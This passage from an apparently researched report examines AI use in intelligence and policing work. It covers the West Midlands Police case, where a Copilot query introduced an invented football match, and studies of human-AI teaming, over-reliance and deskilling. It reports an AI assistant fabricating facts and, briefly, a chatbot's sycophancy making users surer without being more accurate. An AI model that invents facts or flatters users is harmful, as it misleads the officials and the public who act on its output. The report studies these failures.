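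| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted some individuals, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions one assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
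| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Copilot produced the first error. The second seems to have been human, because the chief constable later described the figure of 5,000 as a "professional assumption". The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query, but the committee does not identify each one, so the AI errors can't be fully separated from the human ones.

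Cooke's main finding was that human confirmation bias about how the Maccabi fans would behave had influenced both what the police told the group and how strongly they put it. Seven of the eight errors support this conclusion because they made the fans look more dangerous or the disorder look larger, whereas careless mistakes would probably have understated the threat as well as overstated it. The exception is the invented match, since the sentence about it mentions no violence. The case against the fans would have been just as strong and misleading without that sentence.

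The police also gathered evidence in a way that suggests the same bias. They asked only the Dutch police about Maccabi fans, although the club had since played elsewhere in Europe. They consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban, so they did not hear beforehand from people who might have disagreed. They also had intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to "arm themselves" against the visitors, but according to the Home Affairs Committee they played this down and emphasised the threat from the fans.

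Both inquiries accepted that the police were right about the match being high risk, and Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation. But a report can be right that there is a danger and wrong about its source. In this case, the source affected whether the police needed to protect the city from the fans, the fans from some residents, or both.

AI could have made the bias worse in two ways. A person who expects trouble has little reason to question a search result that describes it, and a leading question can produce a slanted answer, as it did when users told a model which result they wanted from the hospital data. The published findings don't show whether either happened in Birmingham.

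### The checks that failed

Football results are public, so it should have taken a few minutes to discover that the West Ham match never happened. The false claim about the river swapped the victim and the attackers. It should have been even easier to catch, because the police had already assessed the official Dutch reports, which stated that the person in the water was a Maccabi fan.

Readers should also have questioned the figure for Dutch officers. The letter of 10 October gave it as 2,000, and the report two weeks later gave it as 5,000. Comparing the two documents would have shown that at least one was wrong.

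The force had specialists who could have made these checks. Cooke found that some of the information in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Nobody had recorded the meeting with the Dutch police. The officer who attended turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of the notes, so inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

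Several people outside the force could also have caught the errors. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the safety group for failing to challenge the police, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, told the committee he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session, he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted that intelligence.

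Several people read the report, but none of them checked its most alarming claims against the sources. Each could assume that someone earlier had done so. A long approval chain can make this worse, because each additional signature makes the report look more reliable without making it more accurate.

The errors spread beyond the report. One officer told inspectors that the force had used the report as the basis for its main messages to the media. Senior officers repeated some of the claims to parliament in December, after the Dutch police had publicly disputed them.

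### Three explanations in six weeks

The police gave parliament three accounts of where the match had come from. On 1 December 2025 Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told the Home Affairs Committee that it came from "social media scraping", and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. On 12 January he wrote that it had come from Copilot, and apologised.

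The committee concluded that the chief constable had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. Evidence from the force suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first disclose it to him. But others in the force knew by 6 January. The committee found "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in the chief constable, who had been asked directly about AI in December and still had the wrong answer a month later.

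When an organisation bans or restricts AI, its leaders may believe that nobody uses it, and the people who know otherwise have a reason to keep quiet. Reviewers can't tell from a finished sentence whether an officer copied it from a Dutch report, a website or a chatbot.

In August 2026 the IOPC told Guildford, one senior officer and one staff member that it was investigating them for possible gross misconduct. It told two other senior officers that it was investigating them for possible misconduct. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC said that such notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

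### What the police and intelligence agencies plan

The inspectorate published its final report in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report recommends that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, update its intelligence guidance to cover AI. Chief constables would have to put strong quality checks on any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI. New guidance for safety advisory groups, due by the end of the year, is supposed to tell members to declare when they have used AI and to treat its output as always needing human verification.

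With a declaration, the commanders in Birmingham would have known which sentences to check first. The requirement for human verification is harder to assess, because people wrote and approved the report containing the invented match but verified too little. Guidance would have to specify what the person checks and against which source, since a rule that somebody must look at the document would not have caught the error.

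Police Professional reports that West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work. But national bodies are encouraging forces to use more AI. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports over £50 million in direct Home Office grants for specific projects since the 2024 election, in addition to forces' own spending. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announced plans for a Copilot Centre of Excellence, where forces would share prompts, uses and lessons.

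These policies are compatible in principle, because a force could allow Copilot for summarising minutes and forbid it for assessing threats. But the boundary is hard to draw. Looking up a club's last match in the country seems like routine research, even if the answer later goes into a threat assessment.

American intelligence agencies also want to adopt AI quickly. They will need to measure how their analysts handle its errors, and Hood's results suggest that they should record analysts' decisions instead of asking for their impressions.

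### Why there is so little public evidence

Researchers who want to publish generally can't use classified material, so Nitzl and colleagues chose a well-known event and gave the soldiers news articles about it. Real intelligence files also contain intercepted messages and reports from human sources, some of whom lie. A test built on news articles can't show how an AI system or its user would handle that material. An agency may also use different tools, such as a model run on its own secure network with its own documents and settings.

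Experienced analysts are also scarce and busy. Seven took part in the German study, spending nearly four hours each on average, and they were needed to write the answer key. Measuring such analysts' over-reliance on AI would require many more of them, plus a second group of experts to decide which answers were right.

Failures are even harder to study. The West Midlands errors became public because somebody leaked the report, journalists asked the Dutch police about it, and anyone could look up the football results. Parliament could then publicly question the chief constable about AI. A classified report has few readers, and most of them can't check its claims with a foreign police force. If a model invented a meeting between two generals, perhaps only a handful of people could notice.

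Even in the Birmingham case, the evidence about the Copilot query is confidential, and it took an inspection and a parliamentary inquiry to trace one sentence to its origin. The case shows that an AI error can pass through several layers of official review. It can't show how often this happens, because false claims that are hard to check are less likely to be discovered than an invented football match.

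Secrecy also hides successes. An agency may have found that AI helps its analysts notice connections they would have missed, and it would have good reasons not to publish examples. If it measured how much its analysts over-rely on AI, it would probably classify the results as well, since an adversary could learn from them which kinds of false evidence the agency tends to believe.

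## Do people and AI systems together do better than either alone?

The soldiers in the gas-attack exercise scored higher with AI than without it. This shows that the AI helped them, but not whether they did better together than the AI would have done alone. Across the experiments that have made both comparisons, people usually do better with AI than without it, but on average the pair does worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

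Complementarity means that a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing the team's errors with the person's and the AI's. It is a much harder standard to meet than improvement over the person alone. If an analyst scores 70, an AI system 80 and the two together 78, the analyst has improved by eight points, but the agency would have got better answers by leaving the analyst out. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, measure the gain against the better partner:

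Gain = (team's score − better partner's score) / better partner's score

Here the gain is (78 − 80) / 80, or −2.5%.

### Knowing when to overrule

Suppose an analyst and an AI system answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The analyst gets 70 right and the AI gets 80:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 58 | 12 |
| Analyst wrong | 22 | 8 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the team's score depends on how the analyst settles them:

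| What the analyst does when they disagree | Calculation | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 58 + 12 | 70 |
| Takes the AI's side 90% of the time, whichever is right | 58 + 19.8 + 1.2 | 79 |
| Always takes the AI's side | 58 + 22 | 80 |
| Accepts 95% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice | 58 + 20.9 + 6 | about 85 |
| Always chooses the right answer | 58 + 22 + 12 | 92 |

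The analyst who agrees with the AI 90% of the time overrules it on only three or four questions, but scores below the AI because the AI was right on most of them. The analyst who scores 85 overrules it about twice as often, on seven questions, and the AI was wrong on six of them. On yes-or-no questions, overruling the AI raises the score only if the AI is wrong in more than half of those cases.

The maximum of 92 depends on how far the two sets of mistakes overlap. If the analyst also got all of the AI's 20 wrong questions wrong, they could not score more than 80 however they chose between their answers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point about doctors, arguing that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), Hemmer and colleagues identified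 two sources of complementarity, differences in information and differences in ability. An analyst and a model that have read the same forged exercise calendar may well make the same mistake.

The doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues were in a similar position to this analyst. They answered 70.8% of the questions correctly alone and 82.6% after seeing the AI system's answers. The study's counts imply that the system was right about 87% of the time, and that the doctors would have scored 94% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the system's. They scored lower than the system because they rejected its right advice about twice as often as they resisted its wrong advice. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice.

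### What two meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

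People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. Compared with the better partner alone, they did worse by 0.23, a small one. That second comparison varied with the task and with which partner was stronger:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better partner alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
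| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that AI can do while the person supplies the idea. An intelligence assessment involves both kinds of task, so these results are more encouraging for drafting the report than for choosing between competing explanations.

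Two tasks from one set of experiments show that it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When they identified birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A person who is better than the AI can ignore its advice and lose no accuracy, but a person who is worse must accept its advice almost every time to match it.

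These averages are a poor guide to any particular job because the results varied enormously. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly involved software that sorts things into categories.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same team, looks at generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for experiments, read them and extracted the numbers. The October run covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The results suggest that generative AI has not removed the shortfall.

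Having AI agents do the work could introduce errors, although an agent from a different developer rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found none wrong. A bigger limitation is that only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone, so most research on people working with generative AI cannot show whether the people added anything. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it lags behind the newest models.

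Teams of people and AI did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. In 2024 they found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance.

### Doctors with a newer model

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which the researchers later updated with newer models, reported that a stronger assistant did not solve the problem. In a randomised experiment, 101 US doctors who had no specialist training in the relevant field wrote plans for patients whose cases had been hard enough to refer to a specialist. Each doctor handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. The scoring rewarded appropriate actions and penalised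 harmful recommendations and omissions according to how much harm they could do.

The doctors wrote better plans with GPT-5.4, but their plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. When they used AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that if the doctors had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those conversations. So the doctors knew useful things that the model had left out, and the team lost accuracy when the doctors decided what to include. Adding everything works less well for an intelligence judgement, because "an attack is likely" and "an attack is unlikely" cannot be combined the way tests on a list can.

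Other medical trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* describes a later trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors managed patients better with GPT-4 than without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors using AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

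Complementarity does occur with language models, however. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which a conventional algorithm recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. Averaged over three scenarios, this arrangement scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, one without the language model and one without the person. Perhaps it helped that people could adjust the order quantity slightly instead of accepting or rejecting it outright.

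### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Forecasting is closer to intelligence analysis than ordering stock is. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six quantities, including the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things had happened before). The control group had a weaker model, instructed not to forecast.

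Both groups that used GPT-4 Turbo made errors 24–28% smaller than the control group's. Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. When the researchers asked the bad assistant directly, it forecast nearly six times the true number of migrants. But the people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group, so they evidently did not just copy its numbers.

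A question about Bitcoin's computing power had a large effect on the comparison. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. With only six questions, one unusual result can change the ranking. The experiment shows that a stronger assistant helped people more than a weaker one did. It had no AI-only group and no group without AI, so it did not test whether people and AI together do better than either alone.

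A newer pilot did test people alone, AI alone and the two together. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had teams of three discuss real questions from the prediction market Polymarket, after which each person gave a forecast. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

| Forecasters | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
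| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| The market | – | 3.5 |

Of the 42 people who used AI, the nine who argued a question through with the model did better than any of the four models, the best of which scored 4.6 (lower is better). These nine stood out more for curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other points of view than for intelligence. But all 42 together averaged about 13.6, hardly better than people without AI and far worse than the models.

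The nine good results are promising but weak evidence. Ming sorted people into styles after watching how they worked, so the experiment cannot show that a style caused the accuracy. As on ForecastBench, people could also have relied on the market's public price. Ming is preparing a larger study.

Another way to combine forecasts is to average them afterwards. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that makes the same errors as the other forecasters. Suppose an AI system's estimates of aircraft numbers typically miss by 10 and an analyst's by 15. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two typically misses by about 9, which is better than the AI alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both rely on the same reports, the average misses by about 11.

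In practice, adding a person's forecast to a model's may not improve it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and models predicted how business ventures would turn out. The best person's predictions combined with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were no more accurate than the model's alone, and no other pairing of a person and a model was more accurate than its better member. The people and models never discussed the ventures, so the result does not rule out the sort of benefit Ming reports. None of these studies paired superforecasters with the best forecasting systems of late 2026, which would be a better test for an intelligence agency.

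### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If a very accurate system makes people stop paying attention, a less accurate one might produce better decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters no AI or a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their system was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

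Dell'Acqua theorizes that people check an AI's answer only when they doubt it enough to make the effort worthwhile. If checking always finds the truth, a recruiter who checks half the answers from a system that is 75% accurate will be right 87.5% of the time, while one who never checks a system that is 85% accurate will be right 85% of the time.

The results only partly support the theory:

| AI system | AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy with it |
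|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| "Bad" | about 75% | 75.4% |
| "Good" | about 85% | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the bad AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those without AI, who took about 20 seconds. Those with the good AI spent no longer than those without AI. This is fairly strong evidence that the quality of the AI affected effort. But the one-point difference in accuracy between recruiters with the good AI and those with the bad AI could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, those with the bad AI did better, and the difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

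A stronger version of the study's finding became well known. The business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in his book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage Big Think also published, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The table does not support the comparison with no AI, since recruiters with the good AI scored about two points higher than those without AI, though that difference could also be chance.

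Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the most important comparison, missing from the usual reading, is between recruiters working with the AI and the AI alone. Recruiters using the good AI were right about 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. They lost more accuracy by overruling it when it was right than they gained by catching its mistakes. For a simple prediction task like this one, Collins would remove the recruiters. He also doubts that the difference between the good and bad AI would replicate, because the descriptions recruiters read differed only slightly ("very well" and "well", for example) and the statistical evidence was borderline.

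The recruiters with the perfect AI support his argument. They knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they followed it in only about 85% of cases, and they were wrong every time they departed from it. They do not seem to have stopped paying attention. On this evidence, deliberately giving analysts a worse system would be a poor way to keep them alert.

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment judged mathematical ability from a short application, and they could add little to the AI's assessment. The application described people from the same dataset that the developers had used to build the AI. Dell'Acqua expects human effort to matter most where people have information that the AI lacks, but the experiment did not test this.

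### Does human review still add accuracy as models improve?

As AI systems improve, human review will add less accuracy unless reviewers improve too. Suppose a new version of the AI in the first example gets 95 of the 100 questions right, while the analyst still gets 70. The analyst might be right on only three of the five questions the AI gets wrong, and wrong on 28 that it gets right. If the analyst still accepts 95% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, review will correct an average of 1.5 answers and spoil 1.4. The net benefit of review falls from nearly five correct answers to 0.1, even though the analyst is as good as before at telling right advice from wrong.

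Another AI system could do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues had models review or combine one another's medical advice, and found that teams of models from different companies did better than models from a single company reviewing their own work. The gain depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. They argue that doctors cannot keep checking every recommendation as the volume grows. If a second model catches most of the errors an analyst would catch, the analyst's review adds even less.

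The analyst's access to information that the AI does not have is a longer-lasting advantage. An analyst may know from a secret source that the exercise near the border is a cover story, and security rules may forbid putting that report into the system. One such fact can justify overruling a model that is usually far more accurate. An agency could remove much of this advantage by running a model on its own secure network, but the analyst would still know things that nobody has written down, such as a colleague's doubts about a source.

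Analysts may also know what the decision-maker needs. A minister may have to decide by noon whether to recall an ambassador, and a long assessment of the air force's intentions will not help if it does not address that choice. A model could learn much of this if someone told it the minister's deadline and options, but that person would have to know that they matter. In a rough parallel from medicine, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier work in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. In its own small study, nine doctors mostly improved their plans with AI suggestions but did not accept every suggestion. One rejected advice to start thyroid medication before a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

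Accountability is a separate reason for human review, and it would apply even if review did not improve accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a human-AI team that performs worse than the AI alone may still be the right choice where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A minister can question an analyst about a judgement, and an inquiry can later establish who approved it. But an analyst could accept the AI's judgement unchanged and still be accountable for it, provided that he or she understands it well enough to defend it.

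Dell'Acqua could compare recruiters with the AI because he had the test scores. An agency doesn't have the correct answer to whether the aircraft are there to attack, so it cannot know whether the AI alone would do better. It can find out on smaller questions that events soon settle, such as which bases the aircraft will use next week, by recording the analyst's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer. If the AI was right in most of the cases where analysts overruled it, their review is reducing accuracy on those questions, and the agency would need another reason to keep the review.

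## Does relying on AI weaken analysts' skills and narrow their thinking?

An analyst needs independent knowledge and judgement to know when to overrule an AI system, and both might weaken if the system does most of the work. In several experiments, people who had just used AI did worse without it than people who had not been given it. It is less clear that experienced professionals lose skills they already have. The main studies tested students, doctors and the public, not intelligence analysts.

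People who worry about relying on AI often combine three claims: people think less during a task when they have AI, they lose skill over time, and groups who use the same AI converge on the same ideas. Each could be true without the others. An analyst who lets software translate an intercept thinks less about grammar while doing so, but may translate just as well a year later. Analysts who use the same AI could all keep their skills and still write much the same assessment.

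### What would count as evidence?

Researchers who want to show that people think less with AI have to watch them do the same task with and without it, and record something such as how long they take or how many documents they open. Showing that ideas converge requires comparing answers across people, because each answer can improve while the whole set becomes less varied.

Skill loss is harder to show. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a test for tools that help people judge whether claims are true. People take it some time after they last used the tool, without AI, on claims they have not seen before. Researchers then compare them with people who spent the practice time differently:

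Effect of AI practice = average later score after practising with AI − average later score after the comparison activity

The choice of comparison matters a great deal. Suppose three groups of trainee analysts take the same unaided test a month after their training:

| Training | Score a month later |
|---|---|
| Checked claims with AI | 70 |
| Checked claims without AI | 76 |
| Did unrelated work | 65 |

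Trainees who practised with AI scored five points more than those who did unrelated work, so they learned something, but less than they would have by practising alone. Neither comparison shows that anyone got worse, because that would require a comparable score from before the training.

Trattner also warns against treating the gap between an analyst's scores with and without the tool as evidence of lost skill. If an analyst scores 85 with the tool and 70 without it on the same day, the 15-point difference measures how much the tool helps.

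### Do people think less while they use AI?

The best-known evidence is a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers (people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information). Participants reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Lee and colleagues also found that participants' thinking shifted towards checking information, fitting the AI's response into larger work, and overseeing the task.

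Self-reports like these are weak evidence. Participants chose which examples to share and described them from memory, and nobody did the same task without AI for comparison. A task can also feel easier without the person thinking any less. In Hood's experiments with professionals at the US mapping agency, how much people said they relied on a system did not match their decisions. Even if the workers judged their effort correctly, they may have given AI the tasks that needed the least thought.

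Measurements of behaviour are more informative, but they don't all agree. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application when they had the better of two imperfect systems. In colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had such software. But *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors took longer over the inspection with AI. They may have searched less of the screen themselves and spent more time on what the software marked. Lee's participants described a similar shift from doing the work to checking it.

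### Do people do worse once the AI is gone?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Participants solved a series of problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems, which participants could skip.

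| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group, where weak participants could pass by using GPT-5's answers. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. In that experiment, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

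In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had started with similar scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the result can't show that asking for hints or explanations caused the higher scores.

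These experiments do not show skill loss because the test came immediately after 10–15 minutes with AI. The control group had also just practised a dozen problems unaided, so part of the gap probably reflects what they had learned. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and some people may have been annoyed to lose a useful tool. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

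Another randomised experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no such harm. After a work task, participants answered follow-up questions without AI. Those who had used AI for the task did no worse than those who had not, and less-educated participants did modestly better. But the questions were about the task they had just completed, so people may have remembered what the AI had told them. The results might have been different on a new problem.

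Trattner describes several longer studies, mostly of students. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice but worse on a later unaided test than students who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that those who took up AI got higher homework marks but lower closed-book exam marks. They did not assign AI at random, so the estimate depends on how well they accounted for other differences between the students.

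In the study closest to analysts' work, Rani and colleagues had people judge claims in conversation with an AI system over four weeks. People were more accurate with its help, but their unaided accuracy at the start of each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI fell over the weeks. The study had no group that never used AI, so it can't show that AI caused the fall.

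Most of this evidence concerns people who were still learning, and suggests that they learned less. To find out whether people lose skills they already have, researchers need to study experienced professionals.

### Two studies of experienced doctors

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done on days without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

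Pedersen and colleagues used a different design in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers had taken it away. They counted colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so the rates in the two countries aren't directly comparable:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
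| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant change between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had not lost the ability to find adenomas.

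The Polish figures may also have fallen for reasons other than AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study nearly doubled. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that the AI only partly made up for weaker skills, that the new patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors were busier. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, not a demonstrated effect.

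The Norwegian study does not rule out skill loss either. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the drop in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Spotting a growth on a screen is more like identifying an aircraft than judging why the aircraft is there, so research on pilots may be a better guide to what happens to slower reasoning skills. Trattner reports that Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that pilots in automated cockpits lost flying skills they seldom practised, especially mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures. An analyst's ability to compare explanations may therefore fade sooner than the ability to recognise an aircraft, but nobody has tested this.

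### Do people who use the same AI converge on the same ideas?

Researchers can measure convergence by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how close the lists are. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies of this kind. In one, by Anderson and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, than people working without it, but their ideas varied less in meaning. In another, by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian participants who used AI to write about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of American participants.

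Sourati and colleagues trace this to how language models work. A model trained to predict the next piece of text favours common continuations over rare ones, and later training on what people find helpful can reduce variety further. When millions of people consult a few such models, they start from similar suggestions.

This review is an opinion paper by University of Southern California researchers in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research helped to fund it, according to Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* wrongly described it in March 2026 as an Air Force Research Laboratory paper in *Cell*, a journal from the same publisher. Co-author Morteza Dehghani told Defense One that models' step-by-step style could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition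 they need to spot rare exceptions. The worry is reasonable, but the review contains no experiment on analysts.

Similar answers are harmless when analysts agree because the evidence is clear, but dangerous when they all make the same mistake. Suppose each of five analysts has a 30% chance of failing to notice that an exercise calendar is forged. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. Now suppose they all rely on the same model, which misses such forgeries 10% of the time. Each analyst is a third as likely to be fooled, but the chance that all five miss the forgery rises to one in ten.

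Real analysts' errors are never fully independent, because they read the same reports and often had the same training, so the true increase would be smaller. Still, an agency that tested its analysts one at a time would see only the improvement. Sourati and colleagues cite similar theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which shows that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the best one available.

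Sycophancy could have the opposite effect. Defense One describes a Princeton study from February in which a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, as a supply of confirming evidence would. Two analysts who disagreed about the aircraft could each become surer of their own view after using the same model, which would make it harder for either to persuade the other.

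### Arguments from inside the intelligence services

Writers in and around the intelligence services have raised similar concerns. Their essays offer arguments from experience and theory, not measurements.

The most developed argument is about who frames the question. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff (2026) points out that earlier technology mostly changed what went into analysis, such as the amount of data. Generative AI also proposes hypotheses and summarises the case for each, so it influences how analysts see a problem before they judge anything. If a system presents an exercise and an attack as the possible reasons for the presence of military aircraft, an analyst may weigh those two fairly and never consider intimidation. Requiring a person to make the final judgement would not prevent this.

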